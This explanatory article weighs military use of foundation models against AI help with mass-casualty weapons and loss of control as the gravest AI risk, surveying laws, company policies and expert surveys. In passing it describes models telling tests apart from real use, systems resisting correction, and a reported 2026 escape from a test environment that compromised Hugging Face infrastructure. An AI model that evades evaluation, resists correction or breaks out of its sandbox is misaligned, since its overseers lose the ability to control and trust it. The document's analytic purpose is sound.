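# Military use of foundation models compared with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as the gravest AI risk

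## Three views of the gravest AI risk

Researchers and officials who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers is the gravest. Some point to armed forces, which now use commercial AI models for surveillance and choosing targets. Others worry more about AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, or AI that escapes human control. The choice matters because a safeguard against one danger can do nothing to prevent another. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen does not stop an army from using the same underlying model to draw up a target list.

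The three risks can overlap. An army can build weapons of mass destruction, and it can lose control of an AI system just as a company can. Some work already involves more than one of these risks. In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would give more than 10,000 staff access to advanced AI. The laboratory designs US nuclear weapons, and Anthropic said Claude would support its research on nuclear deterrence.

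### Foundation models and their military versions

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) introduced the term and gave as one example GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Such a model learns mostly by predicting hidden pieces of text or images, so people don't have to label the data. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the model's simple processing units. The learned numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

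The term "foundation model" covers more than chatbots. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (2026) treats usefulness across many tasks as the essential property and does not require a model to generate anything. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, likewise counts programs that predict the structure of biological molecules as general-purpose AI. It estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost is one reason for an army to adapt a commercial model instead of building its own.

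Developers can also adapt a model by changing its weights through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised body of data. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) report in *Mind the Gap* that AI laboratories do this with military data. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the contractor Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama, Meta's family of models, to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), Anthropic described versions of Claude with a better grasp of intelligence and defence documents and of the languages that security agencies need. These versions also refuse less often when a user gives them classified material. Such refusals may be intended in a public chatbot, but they are a fault in a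 tool for intelligence analysts.

Other changes do not alter the model's weights. The customer needs the model on computers that it trusts with secrets, so Amazon and Microsoft host Llama on secure clouds for government users. The customer may also want the model inside other software. The data company Palantir, for example, has Claude built into its workflows on classified networks. An AI company can also change the contract by granting a particular agency exceptions to its published usage policy, which lists what customers may not do. None of these changes requires a new model, so a weakness in the commercial original can carry over to the military version. Khlaaf and colleagues base part of their argument on this risk.

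The phrase "dual use" causes some confusion because it has two meanings in this debate. It ordinarily describes technology with both civilian and military applications, and Khlaaf and colleagues use it that way. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave it a different, legal sense. Under the order, a "dual-use foundation model" had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Military surveillance and targeting are not among them. The definition did not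 exclude military tasks, since the words "such as" introduce the list, but the examples are a fair guide to what worried the drafters.

### The dangers in question

The main concern about AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is uplift, meaning how much more capable of causing harm a person is with an AI model than without one. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. That is weaker than evidence that the models do help, and it remains hard to judge how much the need for materials still limits would-be attackers.

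Intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR) is the military work of finding and following targets. It shows commanders what is happening on land, at sea, in the air, in space and on computer networks. One well-known ISTAR system is the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that can also attack. ISTAR feeds the kill chain, the steps from gathering data on a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. AI can enter the kill chain as a decision-support system, software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets and actions to a person who formally decides. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore leave much military AI in place, including decision-support systems.

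Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intent and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues use a somewhat stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) that breaks a rule until its operator switches it off would meet neither description, though it might be a warning. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for such a scenario but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability.

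### Who makes which argument

The military-use argument holds that military use of foundation models is the most serious AI risk. Its main advocates are the AI Now Institute, a US research institute critical of the AI industry, and allied researchers such as Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal. They argue that AI for surveillance and targeting already endangers civilians' lives, and that its errors could escalate a conflict, even to the use of nuclear weapons. In its summary of *Mind the Gap*, the institute writes that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) concerns "are not most pressing". This is a claim about urgency, not about how many people the worst outcome would kill.

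Biosecurity specialists argue that AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons deserves priority. A single engineered pathogen could kill on a scale that few other kinds of misuse could reach, and a model that gives expert help to anyone who asks could increase the number of people able to attempt such an attack. AI laboratories have built similar reasoning into their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage risks as their models grow more capable. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

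Many alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, consider loss of control the gravest AI risk. They argue that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction, and that people might not have a second chance to get those goals right.

### From company bans to use in war

Some of the companies now selling AI to armed forces once promised not to work on weapons. Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested its role in a Pentagon project that used AI to identify targets. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said then that Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons that hurt people, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

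Government policy on foundation models took shape in the autumn of 2023, with CBRN weapons as a main concern. Biden's order, signed on 30 October, required developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. This compute threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Two days after he signed it, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. They agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which expressed concern about deliberate misuse and about control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It does not mention military use. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of that summit. Its 2026 edition has eight chapters on particular risks, including one on biological and chemical weapons and one on loss of control, but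 none devoted to military use.

Governments wrote separate rules for military AI and mostly kept the subject out of the debate about what makes a foundation model dangerous. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons and a 2024 White House memorandum on AI in national security. Agencies could waive the memorandum's safeguards if they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

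Meanwhile the companies were relaxing their own bans. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024, when the company dropped the ban on military use but kept one on developing or using weapons, as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). Niko Felix, a spokesperson, said OpenAI wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon research agency DARPA. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits and later the lead author of *Mind the Gap*, objected that OpenAI had put compliance with the law ahead of safety, since much of warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, said a company could now support the command systems around a weapon and still claim to have no part in weapons.

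Anthropic made its changes by contract. *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that selected agencies could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, including early warning of military activity, while Anthropic's bans on designing or using weapons stayed in force. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists what Anthropic weighs before agreeing to an exception, including the agency's legal powers, the safeguards against misuse and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. Anthropic's own safety framework, a document about catastrophic risk, also limited the exceptions, which applied only to models at the framework's second level.

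Meta's policy for Llama, as quoted by NDTV, forbade work related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, [and] espionage". In November 2024 the company made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors, and in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) it widened access again. The original ban had been hard to enforce because anyone can download Llama's weights. Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had already built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on Llama 2, according to GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*.

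Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, as Fortune reported in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In its post *Responsible AI*, Google cited global competition for leadership in AI and its belief that democracies and companies that share their values should build AI that "supports national security". The same post announced stricter rules on loss of control, in an update to Google's safety framework that addressed the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control.

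Much of the early work was clerical, and a looser policy does not show that the models were used in combat. When OpenAI (2025) announced a Pentagon pilot worth up to $200 million, it gave health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence as examples. The Pentagon soon signed up Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI on similar terms, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. In December 2025 it opened the GenAI.mil platform, starting with Google's Gemini, as Digital Watch describes in *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform*.

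By 2026 the US military had reportedly used commercial models in war. The Brennan Center cites reports that US forces used Claude in the January attack on Venezuela in which they captured Nicolás Maduro. It writes that in the war with Iran, Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and pick out targets. Khlaaf and colleagues had less evidence in 2024. They drew on Israeli targeting systems such as Lavender, which are not foundation models, and on proposals and sales pitches for systems that are. The reports on Venezuela and Iran provide much of the missing evidence of deployment, but they do not establish how much harm the models caused.

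The companies' remaining limits are narrower than the old bans. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI rules out three uses in classified military work: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to rule out fully autonomous weapons and spying on Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a "supply chain risk".

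## What counts as a catastrophic risk

Even people who agree on the facts about military AI, engineered pathogens and loss of control can disagree about which risk is gravest, because they measure severity differently. Those who rank military use first point mostly to harm that is already happening, while biosecurity specialists and alignment researchers start from how bad the worst outcome would be.

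### Six ways to measure a risk

One measure is the severity of the worst case. A mistaken air strike ranks far below a pandemic on this measure, though a nuclear war that began with a faulty AI assessment would not. Loss of control may rank highest. According to the House of Lords Library, some experts think an AI system that gained control over weapons or financial systems would be a threat to human existence.

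The most likely risk is often different from the most severe one. Armed forces kill civilians by mistake in almost every war, whereas no pandemic is known to have been deliberately engineered.

People can easily mistake a risk that is closer in time for one that is more probable. Armed forces already use foundation models, while experts disagree about when, if ever, loss of control will become a significant risk. But a distant danger can also need early action if the remedy takes many years to develop, and many alignment researchers think this is true of loss of control.

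Some harms are easier to reverse than others. An army can withdraw a faulty targeting system, although it can't bring back the people the system killed. Nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread, and people who lose control of a powerful AI system might not be able to correct anything afterwards.

The next measure is how much harm AI adds, since armies bombed the wrong buildings long before they had it. If a campaign that uses AI kills 500 civilians and would have killed 450 without it, AI accounts for 50 of the deaths. The same subtraction applies when a terrorist uses a chatbot to make a pathogen he could have made without one.

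Policy can reduce some risks more than others. A few developers can install filters that block questions about pathogens, and a government can require them to. Limits on military AI are harder to impose, because the government that would have to enforce them is also the customer. The gravest risk may therefore not be the one where an extra year of work would save the most lives.

### What the laws count

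California's SB 53, which the state enacted on 29 September 2025, is mainly a transparency law for developers of the largest AI models. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Under the enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

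- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An AI model could therefore contribute to thousands of deaths in some other way without creating a "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense. The requirement of a single incident also excludes harm that builds up slowly, such as a series of strikes that each kill ten people.

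SB 53 then excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and "lawful activity of the federal government". Legislators added the federal exemption by amendment, according to a California State Assembly analysis. It covers more than air strikes. If a federal laboratory lawfully used a frontier model to help design a nuclear warhead, the risk from that work would not count as catastrophic either, even though help with nuclear weapons is on the law's list.

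New York copied most of this. Its governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced the state's own definition of the harms with California's. Section 1420 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds, the same three kinds of conduct and the same exemption for lawful federal activity. The two states differ more on reporting deadlines, with developers required to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California.

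The European Union (EU) has no casualty threshold. Its AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, for example through harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that a developer must always assess under the code: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Developers should also look for other systemic risks, considering how fast a harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a few people could cause damage out of proportion to their number. The American definitions do not consider whether a harm can be reversed.

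Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives two reasons: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. The second reason depends on the laws of war already dealing with the problem, which is disputed.

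According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law, it may be unclear whether the exclusion covers a particular police or border system, because national security is hard to tell apart from ordinary public security in practice. The exclusion also applies to AI *systems*, while the code of practice applies to the *models* inside them. A company that sells one model to European businesses and to an army would still have to assess that model for the four listed risks, but not the army's targeting software.

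### A mistaken air strike that kills 150 people

Suppose an army uses a frontier model to help choose targets. The model marks a building as a barracks, an officer approves the strike, and the bomb kills 150 civilians. The case is plausible, given the dispute over AI's role in the strike on Minab during the 2026 war with Iran.

The strike easily exceeds the American threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it probably doesn't meet the rest of the definition. The bomb was not a CBRN weapon, and the model didn't evade anyone's control, since it did what its user asked. The remaining criterion is conduct without meaningful human oversight, but an officer approved the target. A critic could reply that approval given in a few seconds is not meaningful oversight. Even then, the model's conduct would count only if it would be murder or assault had a person done it, and a genuine mistake might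 not be.

If the army were American, the federal exemption would be another obstacle. It covers only *lawful* activity, and a strike can be unlawful if the attackers failed to take feasible precautions. A court might have to decide whether the strike was lawful before anyone knew whether the exemption applied. A foreign army would not have the exemption, but its strike would still have to match one of the three kinds of conduct. The same is true in New York, so the developer would probably have no duty in either state to report the deaths as a critical safety incident.

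The EU code does not include the strike among the four risks that developers must always assess. A developer might identify it as another risk to safety or fundamental rights, but a strike outside Europe would hardly have a significant impact on the EU market. The Act would not apply to the targeting system itself if only armed forces used it.

State legislatures have little power over the US armed forces, and the EU has little over its members' defence. The definitions in these laws reflect those limits, so they are weak evidence about which risk is gravest and don't show that legislators considered 150 deaths unimportant. The definitions can still mislead, because a company can truthfully report that it has assessed its "catastrophic risks" without having considered military targeting.

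The definitions also do not cover every loss of control. In both states, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death, bodily injury, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An escape that does less harm usually does not count, although a separate clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to EU regulators, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites assessments that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events.

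### An invented example in expected deaths

A common way to combine severity and probability is to multiply them, which gives the expected number of deaths per year. The figures below are invented to illustrate the method.

Pathway A kills 500 people a year for certain. It might stand for mistaken strikes that would not have happened without AI. Pathway B kills 10 million people with probability *p* each year, and might stand for an engineered pandemic. The two are equally bad when

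*p* × 10,000,000 = 500, so *p* = 0.00005, or 0.005% a year.

That is one chance in 20,000. If the true figure is 0.01%, B causes 1,000 expected deaths a year and is twice as bad as A. If it is 0.001%, B causes 100 and A is five times as bad as B.

If military AI also creates a 0.01% chance each year of a war that kills 50 million people, pathway A gains 0.0001 × 50,000,000 = 5,000 expected deaths, for a total of 5,500. Pathway B now matches it only if *p* is 0.055%, eleven times the earlier value. More than 90% of A's total comes from a war that has not happened. In this example, the military-use argument, which began with deaths that people can count, depends mostly on a small probability, as the mass-destruction argument does.

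Nobody can measure such probabilities from experience. By a statistical rule of thumb, *n* years without an event can rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above roughly 3/*n*. No war has killed 50 million people since 1945, and those 81 years rule out only a yearly chance above about 3.7%, which is 370 times the figure in the example. Ruling out 0.01% in this way would take 30,000 years without such a war. The rule also assumes that the probability stays the same from year to year, but AI models change every few months.

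AI's contribution to the risk is even harder to estimate. If the yearly chance of such a war were already 1%, military AI would add those 5,000 expected deaths by raising it to just 1.01%, a change too small to detect in any historical record. Researchers can instead study individual steps that could lead to a catastrophe, such as how models behave in simulated crises or whether novices do better laboratory work with a chatbot. They then have to guess how those results apply to real wars and attacks.

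The example does not yet account for how much a policy would reduce each risk. A policy that removes a share *r* of a risk prevents *p* × deaths × *r* expected deaths each year. In the original version, both pathways cause 500 expected deaths a year. A rule that halved A's risk would prevent 250 expected deaths a year, while a rule that removed a tenth of B's would prevent 50. A government that could adopt only one should choose the first, although neither risk is graver than the other.

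### Asking experts instead

Since history can't supply the probabilities, researchers often ask experts for them. In 2025 the Australian charity Good Ancestors surveyed 64 specialists in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law about five threats. It adapted the method of the United Kingdom's National Risk Assessment. The experts estimated how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, which meant roughly nine or more deaths or A$20 million in costs. They separately estimated how severe the harm would be if it came, and judged whether existing government measures were adequate. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025) gives these results:

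| Threat | Experts who rated moderate or worse harm at least 55% likely | Experts who expected at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in costs a year if it came | Experts who rated government measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable AI agents | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| AI agents that exceed their authority | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Misuse of models with published weights | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks | 33% | 77% | 84% |
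| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

In an expert survey reported in Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the top-ranked AI threat depended on the question. Experts judged unreliable agents the most likely to cause harm and loss of control the least likely. On severity, access to dangerous capabilities ranked slightly ahead at a threshold of 41 deaths, but loss of control led by 54% of experts to 42% at more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion, the survey's threshold for "catastrophic" harm. The experts' top policy priority was access to dangerous capabilities.

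These survey answers don't show whether dangerous capabilities or loss of control has the higher expected death toll. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) put the five-year chance of harm from dangerous capabilities at 40–50%, with 201 to 1,000 deaths a year if it occurred, or A$2 billion to A$20 billion in damage. It put the chance of loss of control at 10–20%. Using midpoints, dangerous capabilities have an expected toll of 0.45 × 600 = 270 deaths a year. Loss of control, at 15%, would exceed that only if it killed more than 1,800 Australians a year. The survey's top category starts at 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit, so it doesn't show whether the experts expected more than 1,800.

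The survey cannot test the argument about military use, because military use was not among the five threats. The organisers campaign for AI regulation, and the 64 specialists had an interest in the subject and were not a random sample. Both are reasons to trust the differences between the threats more than the exact percentages.

A larger survey has a similar gap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds. The experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. When they picked their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. But that category combines autonomous weapons, CBRN weapons and malicious software, so the result does not support the military-use argument over the mass-destruction argument, or vice versa.

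Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts how much sensible, affordable safeguards would help. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21% without new safeguards and 12% with them. For AI systems with the wrong goals, the estimate fell from 17% to 9%. Saeri and colleagues point out that a high estimate has more room to fall, so the similar drops may not mean that policy works about equally well against both risks.

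A "probability of catastrophe" means little without the threshold that defines catastrophe. This survey defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms. An event that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would count, so readers cannot convert the 21% into expected deaths. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. SB 53 sets it at 50 deaths or serious injuries.

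A single comparison can vary a lot with the choice of experts. An article from the University of Queensland (2026) compared the risk from AI with that from commercial flying, which kills about 150 people a year. It put the AI risk at least 4,000 times higher on one set of estimates and 30,000 times higher on those of AI experts. The second figure is seven and a half times the first, and a change of that size in *p* would reverse the original ranking in the invented example.

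### Objections to ranking by expected deaths

One objection that better numbers would not answer is that very small probabilities of enormous harms can outweigh everything else. If the example included a pathway C with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, it would cause 8,000 expected deaths a year and outrank both A and B. At one in a billion, it would cause eight. No one can tell those probabilities apart, so whoever proposes the most extreme scenario can win the argument by guessing. Ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off doesn't solve the problem, because a large danger can consist of many unlikely scenarios that each fall below it.

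Another objection is that ranking risks by expected deaths treats all killings alike. A government that bombs civilians by mistake is responsible for their deaths in a way that it isn't for deaths from a terrorist's pathogen. It can also stop its own strikes more easily than it can stop every terrorist. This gives governments a strong reason to fix military targeting first, even if mistaken strikes would kill fewer people. It doesn't make targeting the greatest danger to the public, and governments also have a duty to protect people from terrorists.

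The count also leaves out harms other than death. Military surveillance can destroy privacy and frighten people out of political activity without killing anyone. Human extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent all future generations from existing. Someone who gives those future lives great weight will usually rank loss of control first, even if they think it very unlikely, which raises the problem with pathway C again.

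A government must still choose which risks to prioritise. Even if it declines to estimate probabilities, it will spend more on some risks than on others. Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because rules that come too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is milder for a danger like the yearly deaths in pathway A, because each year's deaths provide evidence about whether a safeguard works. It is more severe for pathway B, or for A with the war added, because the catastrophe could be the first clear evidence.

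## The argument that military use is the most serious risk

The fullest statement of the military-use argument is *Mind the Gap*, by Khlaaf, West and Whittaker. It comes down to five premises:

1. Policy on foundation models has concentrated on a hypothetical danger, that AI will help people make CBRN weapons.
2. ISTAR is where AI already has life-or-death effects on civilians, and where its errors could escalate a conflict.
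3. The favoured safeguards, compute thresholds and limits on releasing model weights, do not reach ISTAR.
4. Developers train commercial models on personal data, which makes the models useful for surveillance and targeting, including to a country's adversaries.
5. Nobody can fully trace the data and labour behind a commercial model, so an army that adopts one takes on new vulnerabilities.

Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI and personal data from commercial foundation models.

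That conclusion could be right even if military use were not the gravest AI risk. An army has reason to avoid a model it can't trace whether or not engineered pathogens are the greater danger. The ranking depends almost entirely on the second premise, which concerns how many people military AI kills and whether it could start a larger war. The AI Now Institute states the ranking more openly in *Safety and War*, which criticizes the AI safety debate for being silent on "arguably the most high-stake risks".

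They based that premise on Israeli systems such as Lavender and Gospel. Reports of Claude's use in Iran, such as the one relayed in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026), have since extended the evidence to a foundation model.

### Whether policy overlooked military use

The first premise is mostly right about the rules of 2023 and 2024 and the state laws that followed, because they leave out targeting. But they also list cyberattacks and evasion of human control, so they were not limited to CBRN weapons.

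The separate rules for military AI explain part of the omission, but they apply only to a government's own forces. They do not cover a militia or a foreign army using a commercial model, and the premise is correct that this is a gap.

It has become harder to call biological misuse of AI hypothetical. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven categories, including biological misuse, surveillance and conventional weapons development. An attempt to misuse a chatbot is a long way from a working weapon, but people have now made attempts in all of these categories.

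### Compute thresholds and model weights

Biden's executive order set reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ operations in general and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Running together, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need almost four months to reach the general threshold and less than three hours to reach the biological one. A single threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed nearly all models of proteins and genomes, because they are much smaller than the largest chatbots.

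Khlaaf and colleagues reject these thresholds for three reasons. First, computation is a poor guide to ability, because developers have reproduced the abilities of large models with far less computation. Second, almost no model passed 10²⁶ operations when they wrote, so the order exempted the models that armed forces were already using. Third, a small model built for one military task can do that task better than a general model while using far less computation than the threshold.

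The last reason matters most for ISTAR. A program that only has to find tanks in drone footage needs a tiny fraction of the computation that goes into a chatbot. Any compute threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a great deal of harmless software.

As a filter for general models, a threshold has more to be said for it. It doesn't have to measure danger exactly, only to tell a government which developers to question. Whether it picks out the right ones depends on the task, to judge by Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). The company compared its own models with others, including Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download:

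| Task | Best Claude model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Photos placed within 1 km of where someone took them | 23.7% | 16.7% |
| Median error in placing a photo | 37 km | 385 km |
| Median error in locating a person's home from their posts | 20.1 km | 26.4 km |
| Simulated drone launches that hit a vehicle, using software the model wrote | 20% | 1.6% |

Kimi K3 came close to the best Claude model at locating people from text but was far behind at writing software to guide a weapon. A rule that applied only to the most advanced models would therefore miss much of the surveillance risk but, for now, cover more of the weapons engineering risk. This is indirect evidence about compute thresholds, because Anthropic ranked the models by performance, not training compute.

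Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after it was issued, as the White House told Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025), but California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. Legislators probably would not have chosen that figure in 2025 if they had expected no developer to reach it. The complaint that almost no model qualifies is therefore likely out of date, though the complaint that the threshold ignores small military models still applies.

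Khlaaf and colleagues argue that keeping model weights secret achieves little, because an attacker can learn a lot just by sending the model questions. In a membership attack, the attacker tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Model inversion recovers pieces of the training data from the model's answers. Model extraction, also called distillation, uses the answers to train a second model that imitates the first. It is another of the seven kinds of misuse in Anthropic's threat report.

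Khlaaf and colleagues go too far when they call the debate over publishing weights futile. An attacker who copies a model through its answers usually needs a great many answers, and the company can notice and close the account. The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024), which Khlaaf and colleagues cite, recovered only one layer of some commercial models. Publishing the weights gives everyone an exact copy that the developer can never withdraw, and users can train away its refusals. Limits on publishing weights would have made it harder for Chinese researchers to build ChatBIT, and adversaries' access to military AI is one of Khlaaf and colleagues' main worries. But such limits can't restrain an army that buys access from the developer.

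### Personal data in commercial models

Developers scrape training data from the web or buy it from data brokers, companies that trade in records about people. Some of this data concerns identifiable individuals. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that a commercial model therefore connects ordinary personal data to target lists, because an adversary can query the model about the people in its training data. Developers cannot reliably remove that data after training. "Machine unlearning" tries to remove the influence of chosen records from a finished model, but an attacker who compares the model before and after can sometimes reconstruct a deleted record.

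An army has better sources of personal information than a model's memory, which weakens this premise. Anthropic has pointed out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. The information a model memorises is patchy by comparison and isn't updated after training ends, so a model might have memorised someone's old address but couldn't give an air force that person's current location from memory.

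An Anthropic experiment helps to separate memory from inference. Researchers took a public collection of tweets from 2010, with users' names replaced by pseudonyms, and gave models one week of posts from each of 1,697 users. The models could search the web but not for a user's exact words. The best model placed users' homes with a median error of 20.1 km, against 727 km for always guessing New York City. To test whether the models had memorised the collection, the researchers then gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users. No model placed those users better than the New York guess.

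At least one model reliably located 135 of the 1,697 users to within a kilometre. Of those, 95 had mentioned places such as a dormitory, a street or a named venue. Another 17 had revealed their location through clues such as dialect, local events and sports teams, and the researchers attributed the remaining 23 mostly to luck. The models therefore worked from what people had written, much as a patient human analyst would.

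The pseudonym test can miss memorised personal data, since a model might remember facts about a person under their real name and still fail it. A model may well have memorised what is on the web about a general or a prominent journalist, but a search engine would find that too. Khlaaf and colleagues themselves give the example of someone who used a facial recognition service to find web pages about strangers, then had a foundation model read the pages and infer each person's name and job. The personal data came from a search, not from the model's training.

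The models make analysis cheaper. Anthropic argues that the cost of having people go through available data has protected most people from intelligence agencies more than secrecy has. In another of its tests, models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person in two invented protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. A human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read a typical case of 37,000 words, while Claude Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. The posts were synthetic and sometimes repetitive, so the test is better evidence of speed than of how accurately a model would unmask real protesters.

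In the war with Iran, an adversary used commercial AI in this way. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* (2026) cites US intelligence that Iranian forces refined their targeting of American bases with images from the Chinese firm MizarVision, whose software labels equipment automatically. Identifying a base or an aircraft took minutes instead of hours. Analysts quoted in Defence Industry Europe's *MizarVision publishes AI-processed satellite imagery of U.S. military assets* believe the firm combined commercial satellite images with public tracking signals from aircraft and ships. Neither account suggests that memorised personal data played a part.

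Commercial models are therefore useful for surveillance and targeting, as the premise holds, but mostly not for the reason it gives. Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to consider having developers remove all personal data from their training sets, but this would take away little of the ability that Anthropic measured. They also recommend restricting the flow of personal data to buyers, which would probably do more.

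Memorisation matters much more when the data is secret. If an army fine-tunes a model on intelligence reports, the model might output the name of an informant, which is not available from data brokers. Users can also leak information. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's head of digital technology and AI, warned that typing something into a public AI tool was "analogous to a public release of that information".

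### Data and labour that nobody can trace

Engineers who build aircraft or missiles record where every component came from and who changed it. This practice, called traceability, lets an investigator follow a fault back to its source and makes secret tampering harder. A commercial foundation model cannot meet the same standard because it learns from billions of web pages by unknown authors. Contract workers then shape it further by rating its answers, and the army that buys the model usually does not know who they were.

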